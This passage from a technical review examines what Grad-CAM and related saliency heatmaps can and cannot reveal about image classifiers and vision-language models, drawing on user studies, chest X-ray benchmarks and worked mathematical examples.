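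The heatmaps gave the researchers a useful clue, but a highlighted face alone is not enough to show a gender stereotype. The researchers also needed the pattern of errors and a count of men and women in the training set. Because the test set was balanced by gender, breaking down the errors by gender might have exposed the fault without any heatmap. The experiment had no comparison group that used this method, and a later version of the paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

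### Convincing maps for wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether nearly 1,000 people could use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. It compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. One of these, BagNet, also produces heatmaps, and the other two match parts of the picture to patches from training images.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that most people can't identify, so participants had to rely on the explanations. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared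 with 25% for guessing. These figures come from a study of several explanation methods and don't measure Grad-CAM alone.

In the second task, participants knew that one of the four answers was right and could compare the maps. This made the task easier in one respect than most real situations, where a user has only one prediction and one map.

Participants still liked having explanations, and said they would give them up only for a model that was between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate, depending on the setting. People may therefore accept a less accurate model to get explanations that barely help them find its errors.

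### Searching for an unknown shortcut

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can look for heat on the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody has told the developer what to look for. They added one of three artificial signals to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then measured each network's reliance on the signal:

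spurious score = P( prediction is class j after adding the signal | prediction was not class j before )

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. The researchers counted a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. So they established the fault by changing images, without using any explanation.

The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. When a faulty network saw a tagged X-ray of a hand, the gradient map had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. For a normal network, which ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.56. On photographs of dogs, it was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one. Someone who took heat on the tag as proof that a network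 relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the normal network did too. The similarity measure, SSIM, can overrate maps with large dark areas, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

On hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of the faulty and normal networks differed, with a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But a developer who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and an untagged image has no tag for a map to highlight. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

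Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that there might be spurious signals. They saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other types of explanation, or only the predictions. One of the other types, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

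| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. That conclusion is fair if the goal is to keep a faulty model out of use. The heatmaps did make people less sure of the faulty model, however, even if they did not turn against it. People who saw heatmaps rated it one point lower than people who saw only predictions did, and one point lower than they rated the normal model.

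*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation in this setting. Even if a score detects a difference between explanations, people may overlook it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these experiments with doctors tested whether heatmaps protect them from a model that is systematically wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

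Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help. Then came six patients with predictions from an AI model, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Without AI, 73.0% of the diagnoses were correct. The changes from that baseline were:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
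|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap clearly highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heatmap gave them reason to distrust the prediction, but only if they knew that a model can use age as a sign of disease. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*,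 from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 66.7% of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Training might improve the result, but the study did not test that.

Other studies of clinicians have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from the predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from the maps was not. In another of the eight, 97 surveyed clinicians reported high trust in Grad-CAM explanations.

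*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Since the heatmaps always came second, some of the improvement may be due to seeing the same images twice. The study is evidence that good maps can speed up experts. However, the maps missed or barely marked a lesion in at most 0.5% of cases, so the study provides little evidence about how experts respond to bad maps.

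In several recent papers, experts judged whether the maps look right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier and found that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly. All 100 came from correctly classified images, so the review can't show whether maps for wrong answers look worse. Even among these, 9% visibly highlighted artefacts in the image. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that Grad-CAM raised experts' trust in 86.7% of evaluations. It also found that the spread of the heat differed between right and wrong predictions, which could in principle help flag errors. A general rise in trust is an improvement only if trust rises less when the model is wrong. The paper treats the maps as a sign of plausibility and does not claim that they describe how the network reached its answer.

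### Where the maps point on chest X-rays

If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor might take this as a warning. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how often heatmaps highlight the right place. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality or device on X-rays from Stanford, and three others did the same independently to provide a human benchmark. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods, each on a combination of 30 trained networks.

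Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% worse. These comparisons include only cases where the network was right about the abnormality. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and generally larger for abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, by as much as 56.1% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

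A heatmap can highlight the wrong place even when the model's prediction is correct. The networks were excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and wires, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. A doctor who dismissed every prediction with a misplaced map would have rejected many correct ones. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method causes a misplaced highlight. They also found that maps were better placed when the model was more confident, so a map may give users little information beyond the confidence score.

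### Detecting errors at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested that possibility in November 2026. They trained two models, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each of 12 findings per image, or eight per Stanford image.

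A warning system would have been useful, because 47% to 66% of the findings the models flagged were false positives. The kinds of error also changed between hospitals. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, because the threshold for a positive answer no longer suited the images there.

The maps often highlighted the wrong place. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The rate also varied with the finding. For DenseNet-121, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi.

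To use the maps as an automatic warning, Chapagai and colleagues needed a number for how plausible each one was. They used the same kind of ratio that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculated for brain tumours, with the chest in place of the tumour:

E = (share of heat in the chest region) / (share of the image in the chest region)

If the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, the "enrichment" is 1.5 (90/60). They then measured how well enrichment separates correct flags from false ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold.

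They also built a detector that combined confidence with a check of whether the prediction stayed the same when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it elsewhere. The results for DenseNet-121 were:

| Test site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change when the detector also uses enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
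| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector changed the result by less than 0.005. After accounting for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

In Hanoi, the maps made the detector worse because the relation between plausible maps and correct answers was the reverse of that at the NIH. Among otherwise similar flags at the NIH, those with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as slightly less likely to be correct. In Hanoi, flags with more heat in the chest were more often right. When the researchers refitted the detector on data from Hanoi, it gave heat in the chest a positive weight, but this still brought no clear improvement.

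They suspect that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. For example, maps for enlarged hearts might always have high enrichment, and one hospital might have many flags for enlarged hearts, most of them correct. High enrichment would then go with correct answers at that hospital, even if it didn't help identify which of those flags were wrong. Consistent with this, the median score for enrichment within single findings was close to chance at both places (0.51 for the NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi). Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, also became more informative in Hanoi, so the change isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

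Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were false, but a better one than enrichment. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The study has several limits. Enrichment measures only whether the heat is in the chest, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct lung. A finer measure might do better. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the apparent false positives in that dataset are probably real findings that the labels missed. Some findings were rare, with only ten lung lesions in the Stanford images. The most important limit is that no doctors took part. The result rules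 out this particular automatic warning, but doctors who looked at the maps might have noticed things that a ratio can't capture. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Why a false positive can have a well-placed map

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and highlight a plausible region even when the prediction is wrong. DenseNet-121 has a pooling head, so a confident "yes" requires strong positive values somewhere on the map. If the network has learned roughly where disease appears, the features it mistakes for disease will usually be in those areas too.

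A blood vessel that runs towards the viewer can look like a small round nodule on an X-ray. Suppose a channel responds to round, dense spots with an activation of 4, and its weight for "nodule" is 2. The channel adds 8 to the CAM map at that spot, whether the spot is a nodule or a vessel. In both cases, the heatmap is brightest on a round spot in the lung, where a radiologist would also look. The map has no separate value for the step where the network mistook the vessel for a nodule.

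The same applies to missed disease. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) shows malignant tumours that a network labelled benign even though its Grad-CAM map had marked relevant tissue. For some tumours that another network missed, the map highlighted nothing relevant. Such a map might alert a reader, but only one who already suspected a tumour.

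### Recurring shortcuts and single predictions

Heatmaps are more useful for finding a shortcut that a model uses repeatedly. The doctor and nurse classifier is one example, and early models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays are another. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that DeGrave and colleagues found such models relying on side markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

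This task can be done with a much less reliable map. Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital tag, but its heatmap marks the tag in only 60% of the images where the tag decides the answer. Among 100 such images, about 60 maps would highlight the same corner, and someone looking through them would probably notice. For a single prediction, an unmarked tag offers little reassurance, because the heatmap misses the tag in 40% of the images where the tag decides the answer.

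Looking at many maps reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient maps kept marking the tag for networks that ignored it, and more images of the same kind would have repeated the error. A developer who sees such a pattern therefore has to test whether the network uses the tag, for instance by adding it to other images and counting how many predictions change. The developer also needs images that contain the shortcut and a map for the class it makes more likely. The shortcut must also be visible as a distinct thing in the picture, unlike a blurred background.

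Statistics over many maps may also help monitor a model after it moves to a new site. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's maps had become less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. A change like that can alert a hospital that its images differ from the training data, but the hospital can't tell from it whether the predictions have become less reliable. Chapagai and colleagues recommend checking reliability on a sample of local cases with known diagnoses, which the hospital can also use to reset the model's thresholds.

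## Why one heatmap cannot show a sequence of steps

Even a heatmap that marks exactly the right evidence does not show how the model used that evidence to reach its answer. Suppose a picture shows, from left to right, a red ball, a blue cube and a green cylinder. Someone asks two models for the colour of the object directly to the left of the cube. One model locates the cube and gives the colour of the object next to it on the left. The other always gives the colour of the ball, perhaps because most such questions in its training data were about balls. Both answer "red", and both heatmaps may mark the ball.

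If the cube moves to the right-hand end of the row, its left-hand neighbour is the cylinder, so the model that uses the cube now answers "green" while the other still answers "red". The original heatmaps can't show this difference between the models, because Grad-CAM works at a single layer, gives each location one number and relies on gradients.

### Steps before and after the chosen layer

Grad-CAM splits a network in two at the chosen layer. If h is the part up to that layer and g is the part after it, then

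A = h(x)

y = g(A)

where x is the image, A is the layer's activations and y is the score. The heatmap depends only on A and on the gradient of g at A. Two networks with the same activations at this layer and the same gradient after it therefore get the same map, even if they arrived at those activations in different ways.

For example, suppose an earlier layer has an activation p = 2 for wheels and an activation q = 2 for windows. One network adds them to get its activation for "carriage". Another responds only if their sum is above 3:

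A₁ = ReLU(p + q)

A₂ = 4 · ReLU(p + q − 3)

A₁ and A₂ are both 4, so the two networks produce the same heatmap if their later layers are the same. But without the windows, A₁ would fall to 2 and A₂ to 0. In this picture, A₂ is nonzero only if both wheels and windows are present, while A₁ is nonzero with either one.

In a network with a pooling head, almost all the processing happens in h, the layers that compute the feature maps. The map's exact relation to the score applies only after h, so it covers almost none of the network's steps.

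In other networks, much of the computation happens after the chosen layer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested heatmaps on one such network, which answers questions about pictures. Its four convolutional layers process the picture without the question. Later layers combine every pair of grid cells with the question, process each pair and add up the results. The feature maps are therefore the same for every question about a picture, and Grad-CAM can adapt to the question only by changing the weight of each channel. If a scene has two similar cubes, the channels respond to both in much the same way, so changing the weights will hardly separate them on the map, even when the question is about only one of them.

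### What a grid of numbers leaves out

"Left of" is a relation between two places, but a heatmap has only one number for each place. VGG-16's last grid has 196 cells, which form 19,110 pairs, and the map has no values for those pairs.

Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a train beside a tunnel. The train is leaving if the carriage is closer to the tunnel than the engine is, and entering if the engine is closer. They expect the usual heatmaps to highlight the same objects in both cases. A person can see the order of the objects in the photograph, but can't tell from the heatmap whether the model used it. They also tested five heatmap methods, though not Grad-CAM, on networks that estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle. In one picture, LIME, one of these methods, highlighted the vehicle, but it could have produced the same highlight for a network that only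 recognises cars.

Logic puzzles allow a more exact test because the researcher knows which inputs each answer depends on. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small networks on puzzles with AND (all inputs must be true), OR (at least one must be true) and XOR (exactly one must be true). They added inputs that never affected the answer. Among networks that solved their puzzle perfectly, Grad-CAM scored at least one necessary input below an irrelevant one in 49.4% of cases on average. Integrated Gradients, the best of the 14 methods on this measure, did so in 24.6%. All the methods had trouble with puzzles that included XOR.

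A small calculation shows how the logic can disappear. For two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, these formulas compute OR and XOR:

OR: y = a + b − ab

XOR: y = a + b − 2ab

If a is 1 and b is 0, OR and XOR both output 1, and the gradient for a is 1 in both formulas. Multiplying gradients by activations gives 1 for a and 0 for b, so the two maps are identical. Switching b on would leave the OR output at 1 but lower the XOR output to 0. The XOR output therefore depends on the absence of b, but the map can't show this because an absent feature has an activation of 0 and adds nothing to it.

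Arras and colleagues had the same problem with questions about whether a certain object exists. They left out questions with the answer "no" because no object in the scene could serve as the correct region. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the gradients to reveal evidence against an answer, but this works only if that evidence is in the picture.

Schwenke and Atzmueller think that relations like XOR are rare in ordinary images. Recognising an object mostly means finding a combination of parts (AND) in one of many possible places (OR). They also recovered some relations by collecting Grad-CAM scores over a dataset. A simple classifier built from pairs of these scores agreed with the networks' yes-or-no answers 74.6% of the time. But this method needs many maps and their inputs and outputs.

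Intermediate conclusions are also missing from a heatmap. Each question in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark corresponds to a small program, with up to 24 functions for the harder questions. One program selects the shiny objects, finds the sphere among them and then looks for other objects of the same size. Arras and colleagues found "no unique way" to decide which objects a correct map should mark, so they scored the maps against several regions. For questions the network answered correctly, these were the average shares of the heat inside each region for Grad-CAM and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

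| Region | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the program must identify individually, such as the sphere | 15% | 82% |
| Those objects and the last set of objects found | 16% | 84% |
| All objects found at any step | 27% | 91% |
| All objects in the scene | 34% | 96% |

Grad-CAM put about two thirds of its heat on the background, which the designers had made uninformative. Even on questions about a single object, it put only 9% of its heat on the right one, although Arras and colleagues had picked the best-scoring of three layers for it. They blame the averaging of the gradients. LRP did far better, but even a perfect score would not reveal the order of the steps, because each region used for scoring merges the objects from different steps.

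A heatmap also can't show which of an object's properties the model used. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on handwritten digits in which each number had its own colour. It was right on 100% of the training digits but only 23% of test digits with different colours. When a zero had the colour of the nines, the network classified it as a nine, and its Grad-CAM map marked the zero. Because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the map could not show that the network had relied on colour.

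In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a case similar to the example of the two models. They attached two heads to the same image network, one to recognise shape and the other colour. They tested a picture of a blue cube and another of a red ball, and on each picture the two heads had nearly identical Grad-CAM maps. TextCAM adds words to such maps by working out which descriptions fit the images that activate each channel. For the blue cube, it produced "cube" for the shape head and "blue" for the colour head. The demonstration used two pictures, but it shows that words can supply the property that a heatmap leaves out. They still don't give the order in which a model used several properties.

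### Small changes around one picture

Because a gradient covers only tiny changes, a step that makes a choice can decide the answer and still have almost no gradient. Here is a simple version of the model that uses the cube:

y = σ(c) · r₁ + (1 − σ(c)) · r₂

The score for "red" is y. The ball's redness is r₁ = 1, and the cylinder's is r₂ = 0. The number c is high if the cube is directly to the right of the ball and low if it is directly to the right of the cylinder. The sigmoid function, σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c)), turns c into a number between 0 and 1 that selects which object's colour to use.

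If c is 6, the score is 0.9975. The gradient is 0.9975 for the ball's redness and 0.0025 for c. After multiplying by the activations, the ball gets 0.9975 and the cube's position gets 0.015, so the ball is about 67 times as bright in the heatmap. Yet moving the cube to the end of the row changes c to −6 and lowers the score to 0.0025.

The model that always gives the ball's colour has the score y = r₁, and its map also marks the ball. The two maps would look the same.

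If the cube's position were less clear, the cube would be easier to see on the map. At c = 1, it would be about 27% as bright as the ball. In this example, the cube almost vanishes from the map when the model is most certain of where it is, which is another case of saturation. Even heat on the cube would not be enough to determine the cube's role, since a model that mixes up the colours of neighbouring objects might also have bright spots on both.

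For the model that uses the cube, a separate map for "green" might mark the cylinder. This would hint that the cylinder could matter, but someone would have to think to draw that map, and it would not show how the model chooses between the two objects.

### The path through written steps

In the earlier chain-of-thought example, a vision-language model writes that two carriages are before the bridge and three are after it, then answers "five". A heatmap drawn for "five" after the text is finished leaves out one of the ways the image affected the answer.

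Let x be the image, s the written steps and a the answer. Different texts can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all possible texts:

p(a|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) · p(a|x, s)

Here p(s|x) is the probability that the model writes s when given the image, and p(a|x, s) is the probability that it then gives the answer a. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

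∇p(a|x) = Σₛ [ p(a|x, s) · ∇p(s|x) + p(s|x) · ∇p(a|x, s) ]

For any probability p, ∇p equals p · ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇p(a|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) · p(a|x, s) · [ ∇log p(s|x) + ∇log p(a|x, s) ]

Now divide both sides by p(a|x). The left side becomes ∇log p(a|x). On the right, Bayes' rule turns p(s|x) · p(a|x, s) / p(a|x) into p(s|a, x), the probability that the model wrote s, given that it reached the answer a. The result is

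∇log p(a|x) = Σₛ p(s|a, x) · [ ∇log p(s|x) + ∇log p(a|x, s) ]

The full effect of a small change in the image x on the answer a is therefore an average over the texts s that lead to that answer. For each text, ∇log p(s|x) is the image's effect on the log-probability that the model writes the text, and ∇log p(a|x, s) is its effect on the log-probability of the answer given that text.

A heatmap for the answer normally includes only ∇log p(a|x, s), computed for the one text that the model wrote. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao et al., 2025), for instance, starts the backward pass for the vision-language model LLaVA from the logit of a single output token. Using a logit instead of a log probability changes the map somewhat, but the map still omits ∇log p(s|x).

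At each word, the model computes internal activations, or hidden states, which can carry information from the image to later tokens. The gradient follows these connections back past the written words. In one of the captioning models that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the image enters only at the first step, so the gradient for any later word must pass through the hidden states to reach the image. The map leaves out the image's effect on which words the model chose. It is computed with "three are after it" held fixed, although with a slightly different photograph the model might have written "two".

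A case with two possible texts shows how much a heatmap can leave out. Let the number x measure how clearly the last carriage is visible. The model writes text A, which counts three carriages after the bridge, with probability σ(x). Otherwise it writes text B, which counts two. It answers "five" with probability 0.9 after text A and 0.1 after text B, whatever the image shows.

At x = 0, both texts are equally likely, and the probability of "five" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at this point, so the probability has a slope of 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, and its logarithm has a slope of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. But once either text is fixed, the image has no further effect on the answer, so the map shows 0. Raising x from −3 to 3 would increase the probability of "five" from 14% to 86%, but the map would show 0 throughout.

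Two papers on training language models, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) and *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025), use the corresponding formula for gradients with respect to the model's weights. Both consider the case where the written reasoning completely determines the answer, which leaves only the counterpart of ∇log p(s|x). By analogy, if a vision-language model just copies its answer from the end of its text, a map for the answer should be blank. In practice, a small gradient will usually remain, and rescaling will turn it into an ordinary-looking heatmap with no sign that the main effect is missing.

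If the model samples its words at random, the missing part can be estimated from the gradient of the log probability of everything it wrote, both steps and answer. In the example with two texts, this gradient is 0.5 for text A and −0.5 for text B. Nine out of ten runs that end in "five" contain text A, so the average over those runs is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, the correct value. But a single run can give the wrong sign, and even the exact average merges all the steps into one map. If the model instead always picks the most likely word, small changes to the image have no effect on its text until the text switches abruptly, and no gradient describes that switch. Some newer methods, such as *Saliency-R1* (2026), use attention weights to trace a path from the image through the reasoning text to the answer.

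### A map for every layer or every word

Drawing maps for more layers may not solve this problem. Selvaraju and colleagues tried it on a 200-layer ResNet. Maps from the last group of layers marked the cat and the dog correctly, but maps from earlier groups, which have finer grids, failed to locate them. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly.

Despite this failure, the earlier layers did have information about the cat, because any information the last layers had about it came through them. But edges and other simple patterns occur all over the picture, so one weight per channel can't pick out those that belong to the cat. The maps therefore become less useful at the layers where one would look for the early steps.

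Even accurate maps of two successive layers would not show how the earlier layer produced the later one. In the example with wheels and windows, suppose the score is the activation for "carriage", which is 4 in both networks. In the network that adds, the gradient at the earlier layer is 1 for both features, and multiplying by the activations gives 2 and 2. In the network with the threshold, the gradient is 4, which gives 8 and 8. After rescaling, both maps show two equally bright features. The maps of the later layer are also the same, but removing the windows affects the two networks differently.

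Every map in such a series is also computed from the final score. A middle layer's map shows which of that layer's activations contribute to the score for "train", but not which intermediate results the network had computed by that point.

For generated text, the equivalent is one map per word. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with captions for 1,000 photographs. They matched 830 words for visible things, such as "child" and "man", to 80 object categories, and checked whether the brightest point of each word's map lay on an object of the right category. It did in 30.0% of cases. The captions were supplied with the photographs, so the test measured which parts of the image supported a given word in the model, which may not be the word the model would have generated.

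Better maps of this kind would be useful. If the map for "three" fell on the sky, a reader would have good reason to doubt the count of carriages after the bridge. But the test covered only words for things that someone can outline in a photograph, which excludes words like "after", "not" and "therefore". The sum of two and three has no location in the picture either. A map for "five" might mark all the carriages whether the model added the two numbers it had written or estimated the total from the length of the train.

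*Step-CoT* (2026) presents seven attention maps from a model that answers questions about medical images in steps. The early maps cover most of the image, and the later ones narrow down to the lesion. *Step-CoT* calls this "direct, interpretable evidence" of multi-step reasoning and says the maps show how the model assembles intermediate evidence into a diagnosis.

The maps show that attention changed from one step to the next. But a second model that processed the image afresh at every step, without using its earlier findings, could produce the same seven maps if it had learned to start with the whole image and end with the lesion. To tell the two models apart, someone has to change an early finding and see whether the later ones change too, as in experiments that edit written steps.

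### Where one map is enough

One reliable map can be enough when recognising something takes a single step and the user wants to know where the evidence was. Schwenke and Atzmueller, despite their poor results on logic puzzles, accept that heatmaps often locate objects well. A map that misses the object can also be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues give an example in which a model based on AlexNet, asked what a person in a picture was hitting, answered "Tennis ball". The map did not mark the ball, which suggested that the model had guessed from the rest of the scene.

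They also read maps this way when the question involved a relation, namely whether a person was riding the waves. Two models wrongly answered "No", and their maps mainly marked the person. A third correctly answered "Yes", and its map marked the area around him. The third model may have used the water, but its map can't show whether it worked out that he was riding the waves or simply associated water with surfing.

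Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of task on video frames from keyhole surgery. Naming an instrument is mostly recognition, so the evidence should be on the instrument. PeskaVLP, a model for surgical videos, identified hooks fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.74 (1 would mean no missed or false detections). Yet when it was right, only 6.6% of the brightest part of its map lay on the hook. If the maps are faithful, that is enough to suspect that the model relies on something else in the scene.

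The other task was to name an instrument, its action and its target, such as scissors cutting tissue. An action has no outline, so Cheng and colleagues estimated its location from the movement between frames and added the area of the instrument. They also blacked out the parts of frames that were brightest on the maps of another surgical model, SurgVLP. The correct combination then dropped out of the model's top five answers in 28.2% of the frames where it had been among them. In one frame it dropped out even though the covered areas were irrelevant, and in another it stayed even though the instrument was completely hidden. SurgVLP compares the whole frame with a sentence for each combination, and neither the map nor the blacked-out frame shows whether the model identifies the instrument, the action and the target separately.

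## Heatmaps for each step of a generated answer

A vision-language model computes new scores for every token it generates, so anyone with access to its internals can draw a heatmap for each token and merge the maps within each sentence. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, or trace influence from one generated step to the next. Most use attention weights instead of feature maps, but a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output much.

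### From feature maps to tokens

In most current vision-language models, a vision transformer processes the image patches together, and an adapter turns the result into visual tokens that keep the layout of the picture. The language model then handles these tokens in one sequence with the words. To apply Grad-CAM, the user treats each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map, as Chapagai and colleagues did with their chest X-ray transformer. The target is the logit of a single written token, such as "three" in the count of carriages:

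αₖ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂y/∂hₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ hₖ(p) )

Here y is the logit, hₖ(p) is the k-th number of visual token p, and P is the number of visual tokens.

The user has to take the activation vectors for each heatmap from before an attention layer. The model computes the next word's logits only from the last layer's output at the latest position, so the gradients at that layer's outputs for the visual tokens are zero.

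Averaging the gradients causes much the same problem as in convolutional networks. In a model with one attention operation whose weights stay fixed, each visual token adds aₚ · vₚ to the score, where aₚ is the token's attention weight and vₚ is the effect of its content per unit of attention. The gradient at each token is proportional to aₚ, so when Grad-CAM replaces these gradients with their average, it discards where the model attended.

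Suppose the model is about to write "three". It gives 10% of its attention to text and divides the rest among three visual tokens:

| Visual token | Attention weight | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First carriage | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second carriage | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Corner of the sky | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks a carriage that the model did not use, while a map of the attention weights would be brightest on the sky, which added nothing to the score. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient gives the correct contributions, because the gradient of the score with respect to aₚ is vₚ. This is HiResCAM's location-by-location multiplication applied to attention. It is exact here only because the example has a single operation with fixed weights. A real model has dozens of layers, each with many attention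 operations, called heads, running in parallel.

### Attention and influence

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) ran four vision-language models on 1,800 image-question pairs. All four gave border patches more than their share of attention, and in each model the most attended patch was in a corner. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the top left patch received 6.64 times its share. People who marked the regions relevant to each question included border patches only about half as often as the average patch.

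The corner tokens may still be useful. The vision transformer has already mixed information between patches, so a token from the corner may contain information about the whole picture. In that case, heat in the corner would not show that the evidence is in that part of the picture.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, measured how far attention and influence differ. They grouped the visual tokens into regions, usually between 16 and 128, that roughly followed objects and blocks of text. They then prevented the model from attending to a region in any layer and recalculated the probability of the text it had already written. The effect of a region on a step is

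Δ = log p(step | whole image) − log p(step | region hidden)

If hiding the carriages lowers the probability of a sentence about them from 0.2 to 0.05, the effect is log 4, or about 1.39.

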